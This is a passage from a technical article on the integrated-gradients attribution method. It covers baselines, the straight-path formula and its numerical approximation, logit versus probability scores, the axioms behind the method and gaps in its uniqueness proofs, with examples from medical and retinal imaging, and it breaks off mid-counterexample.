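# Integrated gradients: the straight path, the choice of baseline, and noisy attributions in medical segmentation

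## Background: attribution maps, gradients and medical images

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It assigns each pixel of an image a number, the pixel's share in the output, by adding up gradients along a straight line from a reference image, the baseline, to the image itself. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan at Google introduced the method in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) and formally justified it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It has since become one of the most widely used explanation methods, as Geiger, Wagner and colleagues note in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025). Medicine adopted it early, since doctors who act on a network's prediction will want to know which part of the scan produced it. However, the resulting pictures are often noisy and mark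 regions with no obvious connection to the disease.

### Scores for images and scores for pixels

An image classifier takes in an image and returns one score per class. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan worked mostly with Inception, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. Its output is 1,000 numbers. The raw outputs are called logits, and a final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to one. A "class score" is the number the network gives one class, whether a logit or a probability.

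A segmentation network returns one score per class at every pixel, so its output shows where something is as well as whether it is present. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) likewise distinguishes classification, which works on the whole image, from semantic segmentation, which works on individual pixels. In practice, according to *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), the network computes class probabilities for each pixel, and a threshold then determines the pixel's class. For a 224 by 224 scan and two classes, lesion and background, the network returns 100,352 scores, whereas a classifier would return two.

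An attribution method divides a single number among the inputs. A classifier provides that number directly, but a segmentation network produces many scores, which whoever applies the method must first combine into one. There is no agreed way to do so. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that explaining segmentation networks is less explored than explaining classifiers and still lacks consolidated best practices.

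To train or test a segmentation network, researchers need a ground-truth mask, the region that human annotators have marked as the organ or lesion. The Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset is a typical source, with 81 photographs of the retina. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* reports that two retinal specialists marked and reviewed four kinds of lesion in them pixel by pixel: haemorrhages, microaneurysms, soft exudates and hard exudates. Maier-Hein and colleagues treat such a human reference as an approximation of a truth that is often unknowable. Even a perfect mask would record only where the disease is, so researchers who score explanations against masks have to assume that the network used the same region to detect it.

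### The gradient, and why it falls short

The oldest idea for ranking pixels comes from linear models. If a score equals three times the brightness of pixel A minus the brightness of pixel B, the coefficients 3 and −1 fully describe each pixel's effect. Brightening A by one unit raises the score by three, whatever the starting image. A deep network has no such fixed coefficients, and the closest equivalent is the gradient. For a class score $F$ and a pixel value $x_i$, the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when that value rises by a tiny amount and all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes this rate for every pixel of an image in one pass. These rates form a linear approximation to the network that holds only very close to that image.

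A 2016 test by Sundararajan and colleagues shows how badly gradients can mislead. They took a photograph that the Inception network classified as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938 and highlighted the pixels with the largest gradients. Most of these lay to the left of the camera or above it. Either the network relied on those areas or the gradient was a poor measure of importance. To find out which, they set the areas to black and ran the picture through the network again. The score rose slightly, to 0.9966, and most of the large gradients still lay outside the camera.

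This test is not conclusive. A network may have two pieces of evidence that are each sufficient, so blanking out one leaves the score unchanged. The paper mentions this weakness of ablation elsewhere. Still, the gradients beside the camera remained large after the content there was removed, which fits the second explanation better than the first. On other images, too, the gradients often failed to pick out the pixels that mattered for the label.

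They proposed that the cause is saturation, where the class score hardly changes although the input still does. To see how common it is, they brightened thirty random ImageNet images in steps from black to the original and recorded the score of the winning class. All thirty curves flattened out, most of them by the time the image had reached a fifth of its brightness. The logits and the activations in the network's intermediate layers levelled off as well, so the softmax, which squashes large values, could not be the only cause. They guessed that good training produces the effect, because once a network has learned a feature well, an ordinary image lies far from the decision boundary and small changes no longer make a difference.

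At the full image, then, the gradient answers a narrow question, namely what would nudge a score that has almost stopped moving. In the 2017 paper Sundararajan and colleagues reduce the problem to one variable. Take

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU is the function that returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ climbs from 0 to 1, and from there on it stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero. An explanation built on the gradient at that point gives $x$ no credit at all, although $x$ is the only input there is and $f$ would be 0 without it. The credit comes back if one adds up the slope over the whole way from 0 to 2. It is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, which makes a total of 1, exactly the change in $f$. Integrated gradients does the same for every pixel of an image at once.

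### Compared with what?

In the last example, "without it" meant setting $x = 0$, which served as the reference point. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that every attribution needs a reference point, because people who blame something for an outcome implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened in its absence. Speed caused a crash if the car would have stayed on the road at an ordinary speed, but someone who compares with a parked car will blame other things as well. For a network, a baseline input represents the absence, and the prediction on it should be neutral. For object recognition they chose a black image, for which Inception's score is close to zero. The choice is less obvious for a scan, because a dark pixel may be a finding.

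Once a baseline is fixed, an attribution map gives each input pixel a signed number, which is the part of the difference between the class score at the input and the class score at the baseline that is attributed to that pixel. Positive numbers mark pixels that raised the score relative to the baseline, and negative numbers mark pixels that lowered it. With integrated gradients, the numbers add up to the full difference, so adding the numbers for a group of inputs gives that group's contribution. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, the 2017 paper reports that pairs of atoms with a bond between them contributed 46% of the score for one molecule, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

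Attribution maps are not meant to show several things that readers like to see in them, and the 2016 paper lists two. The first is interactions between features. A molecule might bind only if certain atoms and certain bonds occur together, but the map gives each of them a separate number and doesn't show that the combination is required. The second involves correlated features. When two features nearly always appear together, training can put the weight on either or both, and the map reproduces that split, which may make no sense to a human.

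An attribution map is meant to describe the network, not the patient. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that heatmaps can highlight surgical staples, pen marks or traces of a particular scanner, which correlate with the disease in the training data but have nothing to do with its biology. It adds that such maps rarely separate what drives a prediction from what merely accompanies it, and that clinicians may read a mechanism into them where there is none. A map that highlights a pen mark is right about the network if the network relies on the mark, and it has then uncovered a serious fault. If the network doesn't use the mark, the map is wrong, but it can look the same.

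### From ImageNet to the retina

The method grew out of the brightness experiment, in which the score changed mainly while the picture was still dark. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore computed gradients at brightness levels from black to full and called them interior gradients. For the reflex camera, the gradients at low brightness were large and concentrated on the camera itself. The region above it became important only at higher brightness, when the score was barely changing. Summing the interior gradients along the line from black to full brightness gave integrated gradients.

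Integrated gradients was tested on 100 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the object. On 82 of these, it put a larger fraction of the attribution inside the box than the plain gradient did, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. This is a real but modest gain over a weak competitor, and the researchers interpreted it cautiously. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the attribution also fell on the leaf, and they saw no reason to count this as an error, since a leaf may be evidence for a butterfly. They also acknowledged that they spent much of their time looking at the pictures.

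In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that no test they could think of would show whether a poor result came from the artificially altered images, the network or the explanation method. They turned to axioms instead, and demonstrated integrated gradients on two image networks, two text networks and a chemistry network.

One of the two image networks grades the severity of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that affects the eyes, from photographs of the retina. The baseline is again a black image. The paper overlays the attributions on a grey copy of one photograph, with positive values in green and negative values in red, and compares them with lesions that a human can see. The attributions are confined to a few small spots that match the lesions. Within a lesion, the rim is positive and the interior negative, from which the paper concludes that the network focuses on the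 boundary.

If the lesions were dark, as haemorrhages are, the negative attributions could also mean that the network relied on their dark interior. Pixels can only get brighter along the path from a black baseline, so a negative attribution means that brightening the pixel lowered the score on balance. One photograph isn't enough to choose between the two readings, and it is hard to tell how much the black baseline contributed to the pattern.

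The hope behind the example was that eye specialists would use such maps to build trust in the network's grades and to decide borderline cases. But a clinician who trusts a misleading map may accept a wrong prediction or look for disease in healthy tissue. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations, 37 of which used attribution methods, including six that used integrated gradients. Across all types of explanation, trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting the model's mistakes, and explanations helped in only two of them.

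Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal photographs without help, with the network's grades, and with the grades plus an integrated-gradients heatmap. Grades plus heatmap made the readers more accurate on patients who had the disease and less accurate on patients who did not (P = 0.006). In most cases, adding the heatmap was no more effective than showing the grades alone. The abstract gives no reason for the lower accuracy on patients without the disease, but readers may mistake a coloured spot on a normal retina for a sign of disease.

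The method has nevertheless been used in screening. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a system that runs integrated gradients on a retinal photograph, groups the marked pixels into clusters and draws a circle around each for the human grader. It does this only when the network predicts disease. The stated reason is that heatmaps lengthen reading time, but the rule also keeps circles off most healthy eyes.

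## The straight-path definition and how it is computed

### The formula

Let $x$ be the image, $x'$ the baseline and $F$ the class score. The straight path is the set of images

$$x' + \alpha\,(x - x'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

It starts at the baseline, where $\alpha = 0$, and ends at the input, where $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, every pixel has covered 30% of the distance between its baseline value and its actual value. With a black baseline, the path is the series of ever brighter pictures from the brightness experiment. For each pixel value $x_i$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the integrated gradient as

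$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The first factor is the pixel's difference from the baseline. The second is its average gradient along the path, because integrating over an interval of length 1 gives the average. Multiplying a difference by an average rate of change gives an amount of change, so the attribution has the same units as the score. For example, if a pixel value is 0 in the baseline and 0.8 in the image, and its gradient averages 0.01 along the path, its attribution is 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points when $F$ is a probability.

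A pixel value that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, however large its gradient. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets zero attribution. A pixel's gradient depends on the whole image at each point of the path, so its attribution can change when only its neighbours do.

### Why the attributions add up

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score along the path, which is a function of one variable. As $\alpha$ grows, each pixel value moves at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$, so the score changes at the rate

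$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, which is the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. On the right, each term becomes the integrated gradient of one pixel value. Hence

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The 2017 paper assumes only that $F$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, which holds for networks built from ReLUs. But the gradient has to exist along the path, and a function with a gradient almost everywhere could still lack one along the whole path, because a line has zero volume in a space with 150,528 dimensions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, therefore assumes that $F$ is differentiable along the line. A few isolated kinks on the line don't change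 the result, because single points add nothing to an integral.

In the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, the first factor is 2. The path runs through the points $x = 2\alpha$, so the gradient is 1 up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, as before.

In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) work through the same example and get 2, apparently because they multiply the distance by the slope of the rising half and forget to average in the flat half. This result violates completeness, since $f$ rises by only 1.

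### From the integral to a sum

For most deep networks nobody can write down the integral in closed form. Software therefore takes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The whole procedure is short:

1. Choose the class to explain, the score $F$ (logit or probability) and the baseline $x'$.
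2. Choose a number of steps $m$ and create the images $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$ for $k = 1, \dots, m$.
3. Run each image through the network and backpropagate from the class score to the pixels. This yields $m$ gradients for every pixel value.
4. Average the $m$ gradients of each pixel value.
5. Multiply each average by the pixel value's difference from the baseline.
6. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. If the two differ by more than about 5%, increase $m$ and return to step 2.
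7. Sum the attributions over the colour channels and draw the map.

Integrated gradients does not modify the network. It requires $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes, regardless of the number of pixels. The images along the path do not depend on one another, so a graphics card can process many at once.

With four steps, the points in the one-variable example are $x = 0.5$, 1, 1.5 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the last two. At $x = 1$ the function has a kink and therefore no gradient, but software usually uses 0. The average gradient is 0.25, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, only half of the function's actual change. Fifty steps give 0.96 and a hundred give 0.98. Adding steps doesn't always improve the result, since five steps give 0.8 and six give 0.67.

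Step 6 catches this error. Since $f(2) - f(0) = 1$, we can tell that a total of 0.5 is wrong without knowing the true integral. For a real network, the check requires one extra forward pass, at the baseline, because the last image on the path is the input. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear. The toy function would fail the check at 20 steps, where the total is 0.9, and pass at 50.

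More recent work on language models has used even more gradient points. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 for each of 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for each of the remaining five, for a total of 73,216. Using 2,048 for all 128 inputs would have taken 262,144.

A percentage tolerance works poorly when the score hardly differs between baseline and input, as may happen when a network finds no disease in a scan. Five per cent of a tiny difference is a very strict limit, so an absolute tolerance makes more sense.

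### How large the error is in practice

For a standard image classifier, the lower end of the 2017 range looks too optimistic. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) measured the completeness gap as a fraction of the true difference in score, using InceptionV3 and about 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They compared evenly spaced points with points whose positions they had tuned in advance.

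| Average completeness gap | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| Tuned positions | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |

Even with 128 points, the average gap is above 5%. Many individual images may do better, but someone who fixes $m$ at 20 or 50 and never runs the check is likely to publish maps with a large error.

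Passing the check doesn't guarantee an accurate map either. Too much attribution on one pixel can cancel too little on another, so the gap is only a lower bound on the total error, as Swain and Singhi point out. Measuring the full error requires the exact integral, which *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how to compute for networks made of ReLUs and other piecewise-linear layers. In these networks, the path divides into a finite number of stretches, and the gradient is constant on each. The algorithm finds the endpoints of these stretches, then adds up one gradient per stretch, weighted by the stretch's length, to get the exact integral.

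They tried this on three networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a black baseline. For each test image, they used the completeness check to choose the number of steps, then compared the attributions with the exact ones. The average relative error was about 25% for the small network, 24% for the medium one and 45% for the large one. These errors will depend on how closely the total is required to match, but attributions can add up almost correctly while the individual values are far off.

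*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) found a similar but much milder effect for a related method that divides a score among routes through the network rather than among pixels. With eight steps, the completeness error was already below 1% of the change in output, but the lists of top-ranked routes took longer to settle. They reached an overlap of more than 0.9 on the vast majority of images at 64 steps. Anyone interested in the brightest spots in a map should therefore also check whether they stay in the same place when the number of steps is doubled.

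### Better sums and better-placed points

The sum in the 2017 paper is a right-hand sum because it takes the gradient at the far end of each step. Sotoudeh and Thakur call it a left-hand sum, but the choice between the two hardly matters in practice. To come within 5% of the exact attributions on their smallest network, the left-hand sum needed 137 gradients on average and the right-hand sum 139. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at both ends of each step, needed only 92. On the largest network, the averages were 269, 278 and 223, respectively. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 gradients.

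Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoidal rule on these grounds, although every network they tested had some images on which kinks made it less accurate than both simpler sums. With four steps, the one-variable example gives 0.5 by the right-hand sum, 0.75 by the trapezoidal rule and exactly 1 by the left-hand sum, which happens to be right because a grid point falls on the kink. They found similar coincidences in real networks, where five points might give a very accurate answer and four or six a poor one. They therefore counted a result as accurate only if it stayed within 5% as they added up to five more points.

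One can also take the gradient in the middle of each step. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that for smooth scores the error of this midpoint rule can shrink with the square of the step size, without requiring more gradients. ReLU networks are not smooth, but *Explaining Explanations* (2020) smooths them by replacing the ReLU with softplus, a function of the same shape with a rounded corner. It shows for a one-layer network that a rounder corner reduces the number of steps required. However, the smoothed network differs slightly from the one that made the prediction.

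Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, instead built a network for graphs, such as molecules, whose score is a polynomial in its inputs. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule with unevenly spaced and unevenly weighted points, integrates polynomials up to degree $2m - 1$ exactly with $m$ points. The gradients of their four-block network have degree 15 at most along the path, so eight points are enough, and with eight points the completeness error fell to the level of rounding. The guarantee doesn't hold for networks with ReLUs, softmax or batch normalisation, so it doesn't cover the usual networks for medical images.

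For an ordinary network, one can still choose the points more cleverly. The error of a left-hand sum over points $\alpha_0 < \alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_n$ is at most roughly

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} |h'(\alpha_i)|\,(\alpha_{i+1} - \alpha_i)^2,$$

where $h$ is the gradient of one pixel value along the path. The points should therefore lie close together where the gradient changes quickly. Swain and Singhi estimated these changes on 200 images, worked out the best positions once and used them for the whole dataset. For integrated gradients from black, the gradients changed fastest at about $\alpha = 0.1$, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. The positions came out much the same for different images.

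As the table shows, tuning nearly halves the gap at 16 points and makes almost no difference at 128. It is worth doing when computing time is short, but someone who has time to compute a few hundred gradients gains little from it.

Walker and colleagues instead place the points where the score grows. In one of their examples, 31 of 50 points fall within the first fifth of the path. This helped their own variant of the method, which weights each gradient in proportion to how fast the score is rising, but they found only a minor effect on ordinary integrated gradients. That makes sense, because the ordinary average gives the flat part of the path its full weight. If individual gradients still fluctuate there, a few points will not capture the fluctuations.

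### Logit or probability

The formula works for any score, and the choice can change the map. The 2017 paper attributes the probability. Many later authors attribute the logit, including Sarpong and Commey in their definitions and Feng and colleagues in their experiments. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two are related. If $z_j$ are the logits and $p_j$ the probabilities, the gradient of the probability of class $c$ is

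$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} \right).$$

The bracket compares the pixel's effect on the logit of class $c$ with its average effect on all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. If a network has two classes, lesion and healthy, and a pixel raises both logits by 2, the probabilities stay the same, so the pixel's attribution is zero in the probability map. In the logit map for "lesion", its attribution is 2, even though it does not favour lesion over healthy tissue.

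Lerma and Lucas also show that two networks can produce exactly the same probabilities and still have very different logit gradients, because training only constrains the logits through the softmax. They conclude that path methods should generally use probabilities. The usual objection to probabilities is that their gradients vanish when the network is confident, but this matters less for a method that also collects gradients from earlier on the path.

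*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* chooses logits because they avoid saturation. They do so only partly, since Sundararajan and colleagues saw logits level off too in their brightness experiment. Some experimental evidence still favors logits. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to respond to a hidden trigger pattern, so they knew which pixels controlled the prediction. Methods that integrate gradients did better in this test when applied to logits rather than probabilities.

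The question remains open because an artificial trigger may not behave like a lesion, and Lerma and Lucas offer an argument about what can happen but don't measure how often it does. When only two classes matter, the difference between their logits is a sensible compromise, because a shift common to both cancels out and the score doesn't pass through the softmax. Researchers need to report which score they use, since a value of 0.3 means 30 percentage points on the probability scale but has no such fixed meaning on the logit scale.

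### From numbers to a picture

Each pixel in a colour photograph has three attributions, one per colour channel, which must be combined into a single value to draw a map. Adding them preserves completeness, since the total over all pixels stays the same, but positive and negative attributions can cancel. If a pixel has attributions of 0.4 for red, −0.3 for green and −0.1 for blue, the sum is 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant. Adding absolute values would give 0.8, and the pixel would be among the brightest. Grey-scale scans, such as ordinary X-rays, do not have this problem because they have only one channel.

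The finished map can also keep the signs or drop them. Absolute values show only how much each pixel mattered, and their sum has no fixed relation to the score. For example, attributions of 3 and −2 add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 5. Yang and colleagues found that integration methods depend less on taking absolute values than plain gradients do. A plausible reason is that integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which gives the sign a definite meaning, whereas a plain gradient does not account for the pixel's brightness.

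Sundararajan and colleagues displayed their retina maps with the green and red overlay, which keeps the sign of each attribution. For ImageNet photographs, they instead multiplied each pixel by its attribution. This produces attractive images in which the object seems to stand out from a dark background, but it mixes the photograph's brightness with the attribution, so a dark pixel stays dark even if its attribution is large.

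Most plotting code also clips the values, because a few pixels usually have far larger attributions than the rest and would make everything else look blank on a linear colour scale. Clipping at the 99th percentile gives the top 1% of pixels, about 500 in a 224 by 224 image, the same colour and stretches the scale over the others. This makes both faint structure and faint noise visible.

Rescaling each map to its own maximum can also make a map that divides up a change of 0.02 in probability look as intense as one that divides up a change of 0.99. Printing $F(x)$, $F(x')$ and the clipping threshold next to the picture would let readers tell them apart. All calculations, including sums over a region, should use the unclipped signed values.

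### What completeness leaves open

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. Giving each of the 150,528 values of a photograph an equal share of the change in score would satisfy completeness, but the map would be a uniform grey. Moving attribution from a tumour to the edge of the scan would also leave the total unchanged. According to Sarpong and Commey, two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, satisfy the same kind of completeness as integrated gradients and differ only in how they distribute the total.

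Adding steps brings the sum closer to the integral, but the integral itself may put attribution in places that make no sense to a radiologist. *IDGI* (2023) traces part of the noise to gradient components that don't contribute to the change in score at a given step but still end up in the map. Feng and colleagues compute sums that are exact up to rounding, and they also warn that exactness doesn't guarantee agreement with what a human would recognise as the evidence.

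An example from Sarpong and Commey shows that completeness allows different attributions even with two inputs. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, the straight path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient with respect to each input is the value of the other, $\alpha$, which averages ½ along the path, so each input gets ½. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, only $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets 1 and $x_1$ gets 0. Starting from $(0, 0)$ but raising $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$ gives the same uneven split, because the product stays at 0 while $x_1$ rises. The attributions sum to 1 in all three cases, as completeness requires, so preferring an even split needs some other justification.

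## Why a straight path: the axioms and what they prove

### Path methods

Moving both inputs of the product $x_1 x_2$ at the same rate gave an even split, whereas raising $x_1$ first gave all the credit to $x_2$. Every route from baseline to input defines an attribution method of its own. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be a path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of pixel value $x_i$ along this path as

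$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

and call every method of this form a path method. The first factor is the gradient at the current point of the path, and the second is the speed at which the pixel value moves there. On the straight path the speed is always $x_i - x_i'$, so we can take it out of the integral, which leaves the formula for integrated gradients.

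Completeness holds on any path. The chain-rule proof for the straight path also applies to other paths, because the integrand summed over all pixels is still the rate at which the score changes along the path.

This proof needs more than a gradient at almost every point of the path. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the counterexample of the Cantor staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness for functions that are also Lipschitz continuous, meaning the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input. Networks built from ReLUs are Lipschitz continuous.

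Lerma and Lucas also illustrate the product by drawing the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ inside the unit square, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis. The attribution of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and that of $x_2$ is the area above it. The areas always add up to 1, but the path determines how the square is divided. The diagonal gives each variable half, while a path along the bottom edge and up the right side gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.

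### The axioms

Since every path satisfies completeness, choosing one takes further requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues call theirs axioms.

Sensitivity has two parts. Part (a) says that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and their scores differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this for the one-variable function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where it gave the only input zero attribution. Part (b), which economists call the dummy axiom, requires zero attribution for any feature the function does not depend on. For example, $x_2$ must get zero for $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2$.

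Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, however differently they are built. Take

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The sums inside the outer ReLU differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both functions are zero. Integrated gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both functions with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(3, 1)$.

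DeepLIFT instead uses ratios of differences between input and baseline. In $f$, the inner sum rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½ and the attributions are again $(1.5, -0.5)$. In $g$, the inner sum rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the attributions are $(2, -1)$. Unlike gradients, these ratios don't obey the chain rule, so DeepLIFT's attributions depend on how the network implements the function. This is undesirable because training can produce different weights that compute the same function.

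The function $f$ also shows that two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, violate sensitivity (a). If $x_1$ stays fixed at 3, the output falls steadily as $x_2$ rises from 0 to 2, but both methods assign $x_2$ zero attribution because they never pass a negative signal back through a ReLU.

Linearity requires that if a network is a weighted sum of other networks, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, a pixel with attributions of 0.2 and 0.4 in two networks gets 0.3 in their average. Similarly, the attribution map for the difference between two logits must equal the difference between their maps.

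Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, as with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$. A method preserves symmetry if it gives symmetric features equal attributions whenever their values are equal to each other in the baseline and in the input. With baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, such a method gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal attributions.

### The 2017 argument

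The case for the straight path in the 2017 paper comes down to four premises:

1. An attribution method should satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness.
2. Only path methods satisfy all four.
3. An attribution method should also preserve symmetry.
4. Among path methods, only the straight path preserves symmetry.

If all four conditions hold, integrated gradients is the only acceptable method. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a straight line is the simplest path.

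The claim that only path methods qualify comes from a theorem on cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. In a cost-sharing problem, several participants make demands on a joint project, $F$ is the cost of meeting all the demands, and the attributions are what each participant pays. The baseline is the case where nobody demands anything. Economists already knew the straight path in this setting as the Aumann–Shapley method, which dates from 1974.

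Sundararajan and colleagues prove the symmetry claim themselves. Suppose a path from all zeros to all ones leaves the diagonal, so that one pixel's value is higher than another's for a stretch. They construct a function that behaves like the product of the two values during that stretch and is constant before and after it. The function is symmetric in the two pixels, but the path bulges to one side of the diagonal, so the two areas in the square differ and the pixel with the lower value during the stretch gets more attribution.

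### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that other methods, which average over several paths, satisfy the same axioms. The best known is the Shapley value, which they call Shapley–Shubik. This method switches the features one at a time from their baseline to their input values, records how much the score changes at each switch, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

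They compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. The straight path runs through the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where $x_1$ is always the smaller value. The gradient is therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ along the whole path, and integrated gradients gives $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the variables can switch from baseline to input. If $x_1$ switches first, the minimum stays at 0 until $x_2$ switches, so $x_2$ gets the whole change. If $x_2$ switches first, $x_1$ gets the whole change. The Shapley value is therefore $(½, ½)$.

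Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The symmetry axiom doesn't settle this, because the two features have different values in the input. The two results suit different questions. Only $x_1$ matters to someone who wants to raise the score, since changing $x_2$ from 3 to 4, or even to 2, makes no difference. But setting either feature to 0 would reduce the score to 0. If a network detected a lesion only when it found both a dark centre and a bright rim, and scored it by the weaker of the two signs, integrated gradients could give the stronger sign zero attribution.

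Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, take a firmer view of a similar case, $x_1^{100} x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(2, 2)$. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They find the equal split naive because $x_1$ appears in the product a hundred times. But the product is zero if either factor is zero, so an equal split is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the score would be if a feature were missing.

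The practical argument against Shapley values is stronger. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be switched on in 10,000 factorial different orders. Sundararajan and colleagues note that even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas integrated gradients usually needs only a few hundred gradients. They also suspect that images with some pixels switched on and others still at the baseline cause artefacts because they look so unlike the training data. The dimmed photographs on the straight path may be unfamiliar to the network too, but the objects in them keep their shapes.

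### Gaps in the proof

Both uniqueness claims in the 2017 argument are false as stated. The one taken from Friedman applies a theorem about cost sharing to class scores, which need not satisfy its conditions. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that the theorem covers only smooth cost functions that never fall when someone demands more, and only methods that never charge anyone a negative amount. But a class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and attributions can be negative. The theorem also covers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, and averages over such paths.

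Their counterexample uses the product $x_1 x_2$ again, this time with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0)$. Only $x_1$ differs between the two, and the score is 0 at both. On any monotone path $x_2$ stays at 0 throughout, so both attributions are 0. Now take a detour from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, then to $(1, 1)$, and finally to $(1, 0)$:

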